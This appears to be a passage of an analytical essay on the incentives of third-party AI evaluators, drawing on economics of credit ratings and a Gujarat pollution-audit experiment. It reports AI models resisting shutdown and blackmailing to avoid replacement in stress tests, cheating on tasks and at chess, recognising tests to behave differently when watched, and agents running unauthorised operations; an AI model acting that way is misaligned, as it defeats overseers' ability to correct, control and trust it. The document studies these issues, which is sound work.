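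METR does well by the model's test because none of its income comes from developers. Some of its research, such as the trial with programmers, could also continue if every developer denied it access. Apollo is harder to place because its published rules don't limit the share of its income that may come from one developer. That share is close to the quantity that decides the outcome in the model, although Apollo says it has shared only some details of its policy. An evaluator that did nothing except assess risk for a few developers would be most like the agency in the model, even if donors funded it, because it would have no work without access.

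The finding about good reputations is more troubling for METR, one of the best-known evaluators in the field. However, the agency in the model wants only profit, whereas METR could have made more money by charging for its assessments.

### Two audiences

Frenkel (2015), in *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation*, points out that a credit rating agency wants investors to think it credible and issuers to think it lenient. It can have both reputations because issuers know more than investors do. An issuer whose shaky security gets a good grade learns that the agency is lenient, while investors see only the good grade. Leniency is profitable if the same issuer will soon return with more business. Frenkel shows that in markets with few issuers, an agency may therefore inflate ratings deliberately to build both reputations. The model offers a reason why inflation occurred specifically in mortgage-backed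 securities and similar bundled debts.

Very few developers build frontier AI models, and they know far more than any reader of the ratings about how their models behave. If an evaluator describes an ambiguous result as reassuring, the developer can tell how generous the description was.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually open about how the companies it evaluated influenced its work. The report examines the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR wrote that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise and some smaller decisions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite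 obvious comparisons between the companies.

It is good practice for evaluators to leave out claims they can't defend. Relevance is a looser standard, though, and a wish to stay on good terms with AI companies could affect how an evaluator applies it. Comparisons between companies would also have been useful to a customer or regulator. METR says it still stands by its conclusions.

A reader of METR's summary commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. This was probably true of a voluntary pilot that companies could leave without any announcement. It may be becoming less true because the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly endorsed independent evaluators with access close to an employee's, so losing a respected evaluator would embarrass them more.

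Whether a second audience does harm may depend on what each audience can see. Bar-Isaac and Deb (2014), in *(Good and Bad) Reputation for a Servant of Two Masters*, study an agent, not specifically a rater, who wants to impress two groups with different preferences. Concern for reputation leaves the agent better off in the long run if both groups see the same outcomes, and worse off if they see different ones. These results concern the agent's own payoff, so they apply to readers of AI ratings only by analogy. They do suggest that an evaluator with two audiences should show both the same things as far as it can.

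METR has taken some steps in that direction. When it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on how they differed. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR told readers in an online discussion what kinds of material METR had removed, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato also said that none of the removals affected the conclusions, a claim readers had to take on trust.

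### Scores that outsiders can check and judgements they can't

The chance that a false rating will be discovered varies greatly with the kind of rating. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model completes 80% of a set of tasks when its own data show 60%. Once the developer releases the model, anyone can run 100 similar tasks at fairly low cost. They will usually see between 50 and 70 successes, whereas a model that truly succeeded 80% of the time would have 70 or fewer in only about 1% of such tests.

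Suppose an evaluator reports a 0.1% chance that a model will cause a catastrophe within a year, when its own evidence points to 1%. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 99.9% if the published figure is right and 99% if the hidden one is, so readers can learn almost nothing from such a year about which figure is correct. A catastrophe wouldn't prove that the evaluator had deliberately understated the risk either, since one could also follow an honest estimate of 0.1%.

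Reputation should therefore keep evaluators much more honest in their capability ratings than in their safety ratings. This is an inference from how inaccurate ratings are discovered, and confirming it would require comparing actual ratings with evaluators' private evidence.

Outsiders do check capability ratings. *How to game the METR plot* criticises the way people use METR's chart of time horizons. It found that in 2025 the chart depended on a range of one to four hours, for which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could inflate its score by training on similar ones, perhaps without meaning to. METR's staff have also published criticisms, listed in METR's *Notes*, including one piece on the limits of the measure and another on how much the estimates depend on modelling choices.

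METR has checked other people's benchmarks in the same way. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI agents can fix faults in real software. METR found that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing solutions from recent agents. These weaknesses came out without any accusation of lying, and a deliberately false score would face the same scrutiny.

A safety judgement usually needs one more assumption, that a model behaves in use as it did in testing. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant that has a 50% chance of being misaligned. If misaligned, it would write insecure code on purpose. If it did so at random in 1% of tasks, passing 1,000 tests would reduce the odds that it was misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that could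 recognise a test might pass all 1,000 and write insecure code afterwards. In that case, passing every test would leave the chance of misalignment at 50%.

A study METR published in November 2026 found that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because something in the test looks fake. If a model that an evaluator called safe later does serious harm, the evaluator can say that the model behaved well during testing. An honest evaluator may well be right to say so, but a lenient one can give the same explanation, which makes leniency harder to expose.

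How easily outsiders can check a rating doesn't depend only on whether it covers capability or safety. Users can test a safety claim, such as that a model's safeguards block a certain kind of request, by trying to break those safeguards as soon as the model is public. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier concerns capability, but it is hard to check because it rests on internal data. According to Scripps News, McCandlish conceded that Anthropic's redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work.

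Evaluators can make their safety judgements easier to check by attaching predictions to them. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but couldn't make them very hard to stop. It expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. If this doesn't change, readers will have a reason to doubt METR's judgement, but they will depend largely on METR to tell them whether it has.

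Better public information may also improve ratings. *Credit Ratings and Market Information* (2022) finds, in a model of credit rating, that policies such as greater disclosure can make agencies more accurate. But when an agency is already gathering too much information, these policies can either raise or lower its accuracy.

### Short-lived models, departing staff and short records

Developers replace models so quickly that a wrong rating may never be exposed. In May 2026 METR published its review of Anthropic's argument about the research abilities of Claude Opus 4.6, and by September it was reporting on Claude Opus 5.5. Suppose each month of heavy use carries a 0.5% chance of an event that exposes a softened rating. The chance of exposure is then 3% over six months and 26% over five years. With V at $45 million, the expected loss is about $1.3 million over six months and nearly $12 million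 over five years, before discounting for delay. An evaluator that stood to gain $2 million from softening its rating would do so for the short-lived model but report honestly on the long-lived one. Some old models stay in use for years, particularly those that anyone can download, so six months will often be too short a period.

The calculation also treats an evaluator as a single person who will be there to suffer the loss. Barnes writes that METR has to compete directly with AI companies for staff, because judging the companies' safety arguments takes people who understand the latest research. An employee who expects to leave for a developer in two years may care about only two more years of the evaluator's surplus. Those two years are worth $8.55 million instead of $45 million, so the chance of discovery needed to deter softening rises from 4.4% to 23%.

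METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those of top AI companies, which should make staff less eager to leave. Staff who do leave keep their own reputations, and a developer that wants its safety team to find real problems has reason to hire someone known for finding them.

The evaluators haven't existed for long. METR became a separate organisation in December 2023, and UK AISI is about the same age. Few of their judgements about severe risk have faced a clear test, so readers have to go largely by how they behave, such as whether they disclose conflicts of interest and publish awkward results. A reputation based on such behaviour gives an evaluator a strong reason to be candid where readers can see it, but less reason to avoid leniency in judgements they can't see. It may even tempt an evaluator to slant its findings against developers to avoid seeming biased in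 their favour.

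## The view that evaluators lean towards caution or alarm

Some critics think evaluators exaggerate danger, and most of their complaints concern tests for scheming. A model schemes if it covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers and users don't want. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said these tests used "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines", according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* Séb Krier of Google DeepMind wrote that most papers on scheming lack basic scientific rigour and interpret cherry-picked results to make models look dangerous. Krier works for a developer whose models undergo such tests, so he isn't neutral. But he and Sacks were responding to a paper by researchers at UK AISI, which itself tests models for dangerous behaviour.

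### The case against scheming tests

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The early reports caused great excitement, partly because researchers recorded only the apes' most impressive signs. Then Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped his own chimp would learn to talk, documented every session and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they wanted to see.

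Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in studies of scheming. Many rely on anecdotes, such as the popular story that GPT-4 posed as a blind person to trick a worker on the website TaskRabbit. In that case, a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model. Other studies lack a control condition that could rule out a more ordinary explanation. In one, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about hazardous topics, and it did. They took this as a warning that models can hide their abilities from evaluators, but it could simply show that models follow instructions. Some models that "resist" being shut down had been told both to finish a task no matter what and to shut down. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to telling a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better, a case where wavering would alarm nobody.

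Later work supports the point about shutdown. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a follow-up investigation that traced much of one well-known shutdown result to ambiguous instructions and the model's incentive to finish its task. They also scored the same set of model answers with different AI judges and cut-offs for misalignment, and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. An evaluator that wanted a striking result could therefore more than triple the rate through its choice of judge and cut-off.

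These faults of method don't prove that anyone wanted an alarming result. Summerfield and colleagues suggest that researchers in this field may over-interpret their findings without meaning to, because most of them worry about powerful AI and belong to a small, tight-knit community. Haste is another possible cause, because models change every few months. The post *scheming evals mislead in both directions* describes a detector that reported scheming by OpenAI's o1 because it had scored an empty file as a covert violation. The researchers nearly built further work on that result.

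Haste should also make evaluators miss real scheming, but most of the faults that Summerfield and colleagues list make models look worse than they are. This pattern fits motive better than haste as an explanation. However, the critics were looking for exaggerated claims, so they would have noticed fewer missed dangers. They also admit that their criticisms don't apply to every study, and accept, for instance, that OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat at chess by rewriting the board in 74% of its games.

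### The testers' reply

In the best-known of these studies, Anthropic researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the shutdown. A year later, in an interview reported by Fox Business (*Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*), Sacks said the researchers had revised their prompt more than 200 times to get this result. He added that nobody had seen such behaviour "in the wild".

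Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told Transformer how his team steered the models. When a model tried to email the chief executive instead, the team added a line saying that the chief executive was on a plane. They kept removing alternatives until the harmful option looked like the best one, although the model could still have accepted being replaced. Lynch wanted to show people what the risks look like. Testers who defend this approach say that the purpose of a stress test is to find the worst a model can do. If a developer claims that its model will never blackmail anyone, one case disproves the claim, however long the testers searched for it.

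This is a good answer to the charge of steering, but finding at least one case in a long search reveals little about how dangerous one model is compared with another. Suppose each new prompt has a 1% chance of producing blackmail in a fairly safe model and a 5% chance in a dangerous one. If testers try one prompt and it works, the odds that the model is dangerous go up fivefold. If they try 200, they will find at least one case in 87% of safe models and almost all dangerous ones, so finding one multiplies the odds by only 1.15. Readers would learn far more from the number of prompts that worked.

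A worst-case finding isn't overcautious if the evaluator presents it as a worst case, but it misleads when readers take it for normal behaviour, as many did with the blackmail study. Evan Hubinger, another of the researchers, replied that the team had made the stress-testing very prominent and shouldn't necessarily be blamed for misreadings. Leicht says that, given the same result, readers who are already worried notice that the model can do something terrible, while sceptics notice that somebody prompted it to. Harry Mayne, a researcher at Oxford, thinks alarming demonstrations are a valid way to persuade policymakers but wants to keep them separate from scientific measurement. UK AISI has since worked on more realistic tests, and its *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes simulations of how models might behave when AI companies use them internally.

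Some alarming findings emerge without evaluators steering the model towards bad behaviour. METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol ordinary tasks, and it cheated on them even though nobody had blocked honest approaches. The blackmail study is also weak evidence about third-party evaluators, because the researchers who ran it worked with a developer.

### Unequal blame and the threshold for raising an alarm

Some also suspect that donors who fear a catastrophe reward alarming results. Mayne told Transformer that people in AI safety often talk about using "scary demos" to win over policymakers and then get more funding. Leicht points out that the donors behind many evaluators also fund policy groups that campaign for more evaluations. Neither identifies a donor who rewarded a particular alarming result. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* argues that dependence on a few donors with ties to Anthropic is more likely to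 limit criticism of the industry.

A more modest version of the argument doesn't require anyone to be paid for alarm. Worried donors would probably forgive a false alarm much sooner than a missed danger. Let F be what a false alarm costs the evaluator, in blame and lost opportunities, and M what a missed danger costs it. If the evaluator puts the chance that a model is dangerous at p, flagging the model has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and passing it has an expected cost of p × M. The evaluator does better to flag when

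p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M).

An evaluator that considers a missed danger four times as bad as a false alarm would flag a model if its chance of being dangerous were above 20%. One whose donors would never forgive a miss might consider it 19 times as bad, and would flag any model above 5%. One that could lose its access by offending a developer might consider the two errors equally bad, and would flag only above 50%. If the evidence points to a 10% chance of danger, only the evaluator with the unforgiving donors would flag the model, while at 30% all but the one worried about access would.

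These pressures can also cancel out. An evaluator that fears both its donors and the developer, with an F of 4 and an M of 16, is back at a threshold of 20%.

A low threshold isn't necessarily a bias. If missing a danger would do the public 19 times as much harm as a needless delay, the public should want evaluators to flag any danger that is at least 5% likely. The evaluator is biased only if the ratio of harms is different for the evaluator than for the public.

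The threshold for acting is also separate from the evidence of danger. Summerfield and colleagues reject the argument that scheming could be so catastrophic that researchers should accept any kind of data as evidence of it. They say this invites groupthink and would damage the field's credibility. The formula supports their position, because a higher M lowers the probability at which an evaluator should act but does not change the probability of danger. An evaluator that finds an 8% chance of danger can publish that figure and let readers apply their own thresholds. If it writes only that the model is dangerous, many readers will assume a much higher chance, which makes the rating overcautious.

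### Warnings that nobody tests

In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025) derive a similar threshold for an expert who recommends either a safe option or a risky one. Others can judge the expert only if somebody takes the risk, because choosing the safe option doesn't show how the risky one would have turned out. If a visible failure would lower the expert's reputation by 3 units and a success would raise it by 1, the expert recommends the risk only when the chance of success is above 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%.

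The threshold for recommending a risk can rise with fame if failure hurts a famous expert more and success adds little to their reputation. A loss of 9 units from failure raises the threshold to 90%. For an evaluator, passing a model resembles recommending the risk, so the best-known evaluators should be the most reluctant to call a model safe. Mathis and colleagues predicted the opposite for credit rating agencies, with the most reputable agency inflating its ratings. The predictions differ because issuers pay those agencies for good ratings, while the expert in Lukyanov and Vlasova's model cares only about reputation.

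Their model also assumes that people follow cautious advice. In AI, developers usually release a model whatever outside evaluators have found, so people can also see whether warnings were right. Leicht expects sceptics to accuse evaluators of crying wolf whenever a model they worried about does no harm. Sacks's remark about blackmail is one such accusation. The prospect of these accusations raises F and should make evaluators less ready to flag.

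The accusation is often unfair. An evaluator that gave a model an 8% chance of being dangerous also gave it a 92% chance of being harmless. By its own estimates, the chance of every such model turning out harmless would fall below 5% only after 36 models.

### Reporting what readers expect

An adviser's wish to look competent can distort its reports even when nobody suspects it of bias, an effect economists call reputational herding. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) recounts that Scharfstein and Stein (1990) noted that managers who want to seem clever sometimes have a reason to say what is expected. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) says Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) showed that this incentive generally rules out fully truthful reports.

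Suppose readers believe that 90% of models are safe. Half of all evaluators are skilled and always right, and the other half guess at random with even odds. Nobody knows which evaluators are skilled, including the evaluators themselves. A skilled evaluator reports danger 10% of the time and an unskilled one 50% of the time. Readers should therefore put the chance that an evaluator is skilled at 10/60, or 17%, if it reports "dangerous", and at 90/140, or 64%, if it reports "safe", so an evaluator that finds danger can look more competent by reporting that the model is safe.

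Herding can make ratings too lenient when readers expect the model to be safe and too cautious when they expect it to be dangerous. If an evaluator's donors expect danger and the developer expects a clean report, the evaluator will lean towards the expectations of whichever audience it most wants to impress.

Some circumstances weaken this incentive. Hörner and Onuchic study a judge who has some information of her own and must choose between an expert and an impostor. If she favours the more extreme claim whenever both are plausible, the expert does best by telling the truth. If she chooses at random in those cases, the expert again has an incentive to say what is expected.

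### Slanting against a suspected bias

Morris considers an adviser who is honest but might not seem so, such as a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad policy. If she tells a policymaker this, he will think it more likely that she is racist and pay less attention to her advice on other matters. She may therefore recommend a policy she thinks is wrong so that he will listen to her later, even though she wants exactly what he wants and doesn't value her reputation for its own sake.

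The same thing can happen to an honest evaluator that readers suspect of being captured, meaning that it serves the developers it rates. Suppose its tests are right 90% of the time, half of all models are safe, and readers see a 30% chance that it is captured and would call every model safe. After it reports that a model is safe, readers' estimate of the chance that it is honest falls from 70% to 54%, and recovers only to 68% if they later learn that the model was safe. A report of danger, right or wrong, convinces them that the evaluator is honest, because a captured evaluator would never make one. An honest evaluator therefore has a reason to report danger in doubtful cases.

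The incentive is reversed for an evaluator suspected of alarmism. Each warning it issues, even a correct one, reduces trust in it, so an honest evaluator has a reason to understate danger. If Sacks's criticisms persuade enough people, they could make evaluators too lenient.

Readers lose information either way, and Morris finds that advice conveys nothing if advisers care enough about their reputations. But suspicion also restrains advisers who really are biased and helps readers identify them. In his model, any of these effects can outweigh the others.

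Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, describe an extreme case in which concern for reputation destroys all the value of a relationship. In their example, motorists can't tell whether a mechanic is the kind who does expensive, needless repairs. An honest mechanic avoids even necessary expensive repairs to look honest, so motorists stop coming. Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, find that this can happen when customers are free to stay away and everything that would attract them might also be taken as a sign of a bad supplier. An evaluator suspected of alarmism could lose its readers this way if they come only for warnings and take each warning as further alarmism. So could an evaluator suspected of capture, if readers come only to learn which models are safe and take each favourable rating as a sign of capture. Ely and Välimäki also show that the collapse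 is avoidable when everyone involved has long-run aims. Governments, donors and developers deal with the same evaluators year after year, so such a collapse seems unlikely.

Herding depends on what readers think of the model, and Morris's slant depends on what they think of the evaluator. The table combines them.

| What readers suspect of the evaluator | They expect the model to be safe | They expect the model to be dangerous |
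|---|---|---|
| Capture by developers | The pressures conflict | Both push towards alarm |
| Alarmism | Both push towards leniency | The pressures conflict |

These are predictions from theory, and a reader can't reliably detect the slant from the outside. A blunt "safe" from an evaluator suspected of capture isn't proof of honesty, even if it seems likely to make readers trust the evaluator less. Chen and Ishida (2015) show that unbiased experts sometimes deliberately take the suspect position because it helps their reputation.

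### When "cannot rule out" is accurate

An evaluator that says it "cannot rule out" a danger is hard to prove wrong, because it has warned of harm without predicting it. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022) presents a model in which both competent and incompetent experts withhold information to protect their reputations. A vague hedge lets an evaluator withhold information while appearing to report a finding.

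Sometimes, though, a hedge is informative because it conveys all the evaluator knows, including the limits of its tests. OpenAI claimed to have fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards before launch, but UK AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). UK AISI therefore could not honestly have said that the safeguards worked. Even a complete test leaves some doubt. If a model passes all 300 tests it is given, its true failure rate could still be 1%, because a model with that rate would pass them all about 5% of the time. A rate of 2% is much less plausible, because a model with that rate would pass them all only about 0.2% of the time.

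A hedge protects the evaluator but tells readers nothing if the evaluator would have written it whatever the tests showed. If an evaluator writes "cannot rule out" about 95% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones, the phrase should raise a reader's estimate of the chance of danger from 20% to only 21%. Readers can check whether the evaluator's earlier reports ruled out the danger for any models, and whether the current report states what result would have changed its conclusion.

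A hedge is also more believable when it makes the evaluator's own work look less useful. In *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, Apollo Research says it finds it hard to make clear real-world recommendations from its scheming tests. An evaluator trying to impress donors or customers would have good reason to leave that out.

### Frightening results that suit developers

Evaluators may lean towards alarm because they fear blame or want to look independent. Leicht argues that developers can encourage alarm too. Evaluators get more attention for showing that a model can do something new and frightening than for measuring how often it does so. A model that misbehaves in 1% of runs makes almost as good a headline as one that misbehaves in 50%. Such results are good publicity for developers, which can promote these findings by deciding who gets access to a model and what goes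 into its system card.

If Leicht is right, an evaluator that depends on a developer may gain by exaggerating. In the earlier condition for softening a finding, G was the reward for pleasing the developer, and that reward could come from exaggeration as well as leniency.

The argument is strongest for capability ratings. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra's score on a hacking test, but no customer wants a model that deceives its users or has safeguards that fail. An evaluator that wanted to please the developer would therefore exaggerate the model's capabilities and play down any deception or safeguard failures.

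METR's report on Sol doesn't fit that description. The longest of its three time horizons would have been excellent publicity for OpenAI, but METR endorsed none of them. This is only one report, from an evaluator that takes no money from developers, so it can't show what a more financially dependent evaluator would do.

When OpenAI's o1 was a recent model, Leicht complained that alarming findings had no effect on releases. Such findings are probably less welcome to developers now, because Sol's "High" rating brings safeguards that hinder some harmless users. The most convenient rating for a developer today may be one that makes its model sound formidable but falls just short of the level at which the developer's own policy requires more protection. An evaluator could reach that rating by exaggerating a weak model's abilities or by understating the danger of a strong one, and readers who saw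 only the rating could not tell which.

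## Does it matter who pays the evaluator?

Theoretical models of payment and reputation can predict almost any bias, depending on what the evaluator stands to gain and from whom. Changing who pays and seeing what happens to the ratings is a more direct test of whether payment matters. Nobody has done this with AI evaluators, but there is good evidence from pollution audits and bond ratings.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

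Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, whom the factory chooses and pays. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) explains that the state regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and that no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile mill, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

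The researchers randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions for a new system, which ran for two years. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. Auditors in the most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and those in the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

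Near the end, the engineers also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors had reported readings just under the limit at 73% of the plants, while the engineers found such readings at only 19%.

Across all pollutants, about 56% of readings at these plants were truly within the limits, but auditors reported about 85% as compliant, a gap of 29 percentage points due to false reports. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 points, or about 80%. This made a pass much more informative. If auditors never reported a compliant reading as over the limit, about a third of the "compliant" readings were wrong under the old system, compared with about 8% under the new one.

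Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied. So the improvement can't have come from better or more honest firms joining the new system. But the new rules did not end false reporting. Auditors still reported that 39% of plants were just under the particle limit, while the engineers found 14% there.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This was mostly because the dirtiest plants had cut their water pollution, though the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Plants had good reason to fear an honest report, since the regulator had cut off water or power to about one in ten of them in the year before the study. AI developers have much less to fear from an unfavourable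 rating, so more honest ratings might not change their behaviour as much.

### Why the experiment can't isolate payment

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package because they had too few factories to test each one separately. The result is hard to interpret because each change affects a different term in the softening condition, G > q × V. An auditor whose job and fee no longer depend on the factory has less to gain from leniency, so G falls. Re-checks raise the chance of discovery, q. A fee that covers the cost of real work makes the job more worth keeping, which raises V.

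In the earlier example, an evaluator softened a finding to gain $2 million, at a 3% risk of being discovered and losing a reputation worth $45 million. Any one of these changes would make it honest: halving the gain to $1 million, raising the chance of discovery to 5%, or raising the value of its reputation to $70 million. If all three changed together and the evaluator became honest, nobody could tell which change had been necessary.

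When a bonus for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that paying for accuracy had an effect of its own, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so there was no random comparison group. There is also tentative evidence that auditors reported more accurately at old-system plants after an engineer had recently re-checked one of their clients in that system. Neither finding shows what would happen if only who paid the auditors changed.

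The researchers doubt that any one of the changes would have worked well alone. If a central pool had paid the auditors but factories had still chosen them, a factory could have looked for a lenient one. If the researchers had assigned auditors at random without re-checking their work, a factory could have paid its auditor on the side. The experiment is strong evidence that incentives can change what auditors report, but it doesn't establish that banning payment from the rated company would be enough.

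### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

In the early 1970s, the American credit rating agencies Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) rated many of the same bonds but charged different customers. In 1970, Moody's had begun charging the companies that issued bonds, while S&P charged investors until July 1974, when it also switched to charging issuers. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used this difference in timing to estimate how the switch affected S&P's ratings.

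Before 1974, S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. Afterwards the difference disappeared. A change in the economy or in the quality of bonds should have affected both agencies' ratings, so it can't easily explain why S&P's rose relative to Moody's.

Jiang and colleagues estimate that S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to raising one bond in five by a full category. The higher ratings cut borrowing costs by about a tenth of a percentage point, which saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had relaxed its standards generally, other ratings should have risen too.

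This evidence isolates the effect of payment better than the Gujarat experiment, because S&P changed who paid it without also introducing random assignment or re-checks. But S&P chose when to switch, and it may have changed other practices at the same time. Also, no one measured the bonds' true quality the way engineers in Gujarat measured pollution.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) offers a more favourable reading of the same history. It finds that after the change, agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely in predicting defaults. More optimistic ratings from these agencies also predicted higher future profits. The proposed explanation is that a contract with the issuer gives an agency more private information. On this view, S&P had been rating some bonds too low because it knew too little about them.

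The two readings can both be partly true. Issuers of risky bonds had the most to gain from leniency, but they may also have had the most to gain from explaining their finances privately. An agency could have become better informed about these issuers and also somewhat too generous to them. The higher ratings therefore don't prove that the agency was lenient in the strict sense of rating bonds higher than its own evidence supported.

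AI evaluators face the same ambiguity. A developer that hires an evaluator may also give it internal records that an unpaid evaluator doesn't see. If the paid evaluator then gives a more favorable rating, readers can't tell from the ratings alone whether it was lenient or better informed.

### Developers as payers

Anthropic now pays an evaluator directly. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic to test its models and their safeguards. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations, though neither has said how much of that will be fees.

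According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic said it would pay for Accenture's work because it was important and urgent, but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Anthropic defends the arrangement as a stopgap, since there is no general system yet for funding independent evaluation. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the deal isn't exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can add other evaluators.

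Accenture also has a large commercial interest in Anthropic's success. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies would form a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture was already the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture could therefore lose consulting work as well as its evaluation contract over a damaging report on Claude.

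On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independence should mean for evaluators inside AI companies. The letter, as quoted in The Straits Times, set the condition that evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business" with developers. Accenture's arrangement does not appear to meet that condition.

Such a deal creates an incentive for lenient safety ratings and generous capability ratings. The incentive may be weaker than one would expect from the sums involved, because Accenture has many other clients, and some of them would suffer if it missed a fault in a model it had helped them install. In Mathis and colleagues' model, other income can keep a rating agency honest, but only if inflating ratings doesn't also help to earn that income. Some of Accenture's consulting income doesn't meet this condition,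 because it depends on persuading companies to use Claude.

Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC (2026) that without government oversight evaluators could depend on AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom promotes licensed independent verification organizations. Developers would also pay these evaluators under most current schemes, so Freedman's argument relies on the licensing authority to counteract the influence of that payment.

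### Donors, customers and governments as payers

Donors have recently given evaluators much more money. CNBC reported that METR received commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff at the time. It took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

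A donor who fears an AI catastrophe could push an evaluator towards overcautious ratings. One who owns shares in a developer could encourage leniency towards that developer, and perhaps severity towards its rivals. Some donors may have both motives. The newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn is the main funder of SaferAI, which grades developers' safety practices, and that he led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first, but it has also lowered the company's score three times. The newsletter is anonymous and some of its totals conflict, so its account needs further checking.

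Unsteady donations can also make an evaluator think more about the short term, and so care less about protecting its reputation. The newsletter reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, had revenue of $10 million in 2023 but only $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. A large endowment or a long-term grant would reduce this problem, and might make the evaluator less dependent on any one donor's approval.

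Investors have started to fund evaluators too. Vals AI announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year, its chief executive told CNBC. Investors in a company like Vals want it to grow. If most of its revenue comes from law firms and banks, accurate scores should help it grow, because these customers lose money when they buy the wrong model. If developers become the main customers, the same investors would have reason to favour lenient scores.

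Customers can bias ratings as well. An investor who owns a bond benefits from a high rating, while one who hopes to buy it cheaply benefits from a low one. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes a study in which participants' credit ratings leaned towards the positions of their investor clients. Closer scrutiny by the rated company's own investors reduced this bias. By analogy, a bank choosing between AI models should want a strict evaluation, but after it has spent millions installing one, some of its managers may prefer a report that supports their choice.

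Governments fund UK AISI and CAISI. A government that wants to attract AI companies has reason to favour lenient ratings of domestic models, while officials who expect to be blamed for an accident have reason to favour cautious ones. A government may also want a rival country's models to look weak or unsafe. A publicly funded institute does not need fees from developers, but ministers can usually replace its leadership or cut its budget more easily than a developer can influence a well-funded charity.

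The table sets out these predictions. They describe the direction in which each payer's interests push, not findings about how the named evaluators behave.

| Who pays | Example | Predicted bias in safety ratings | Predicted bias in capability ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Accenture at Anthropic | Lenient | Generous, except near a level that requires extra safeguards |
| Donors worried about catastrophe | Some donors to AI safety groups | Overcautious | Generous for dangerous skills |
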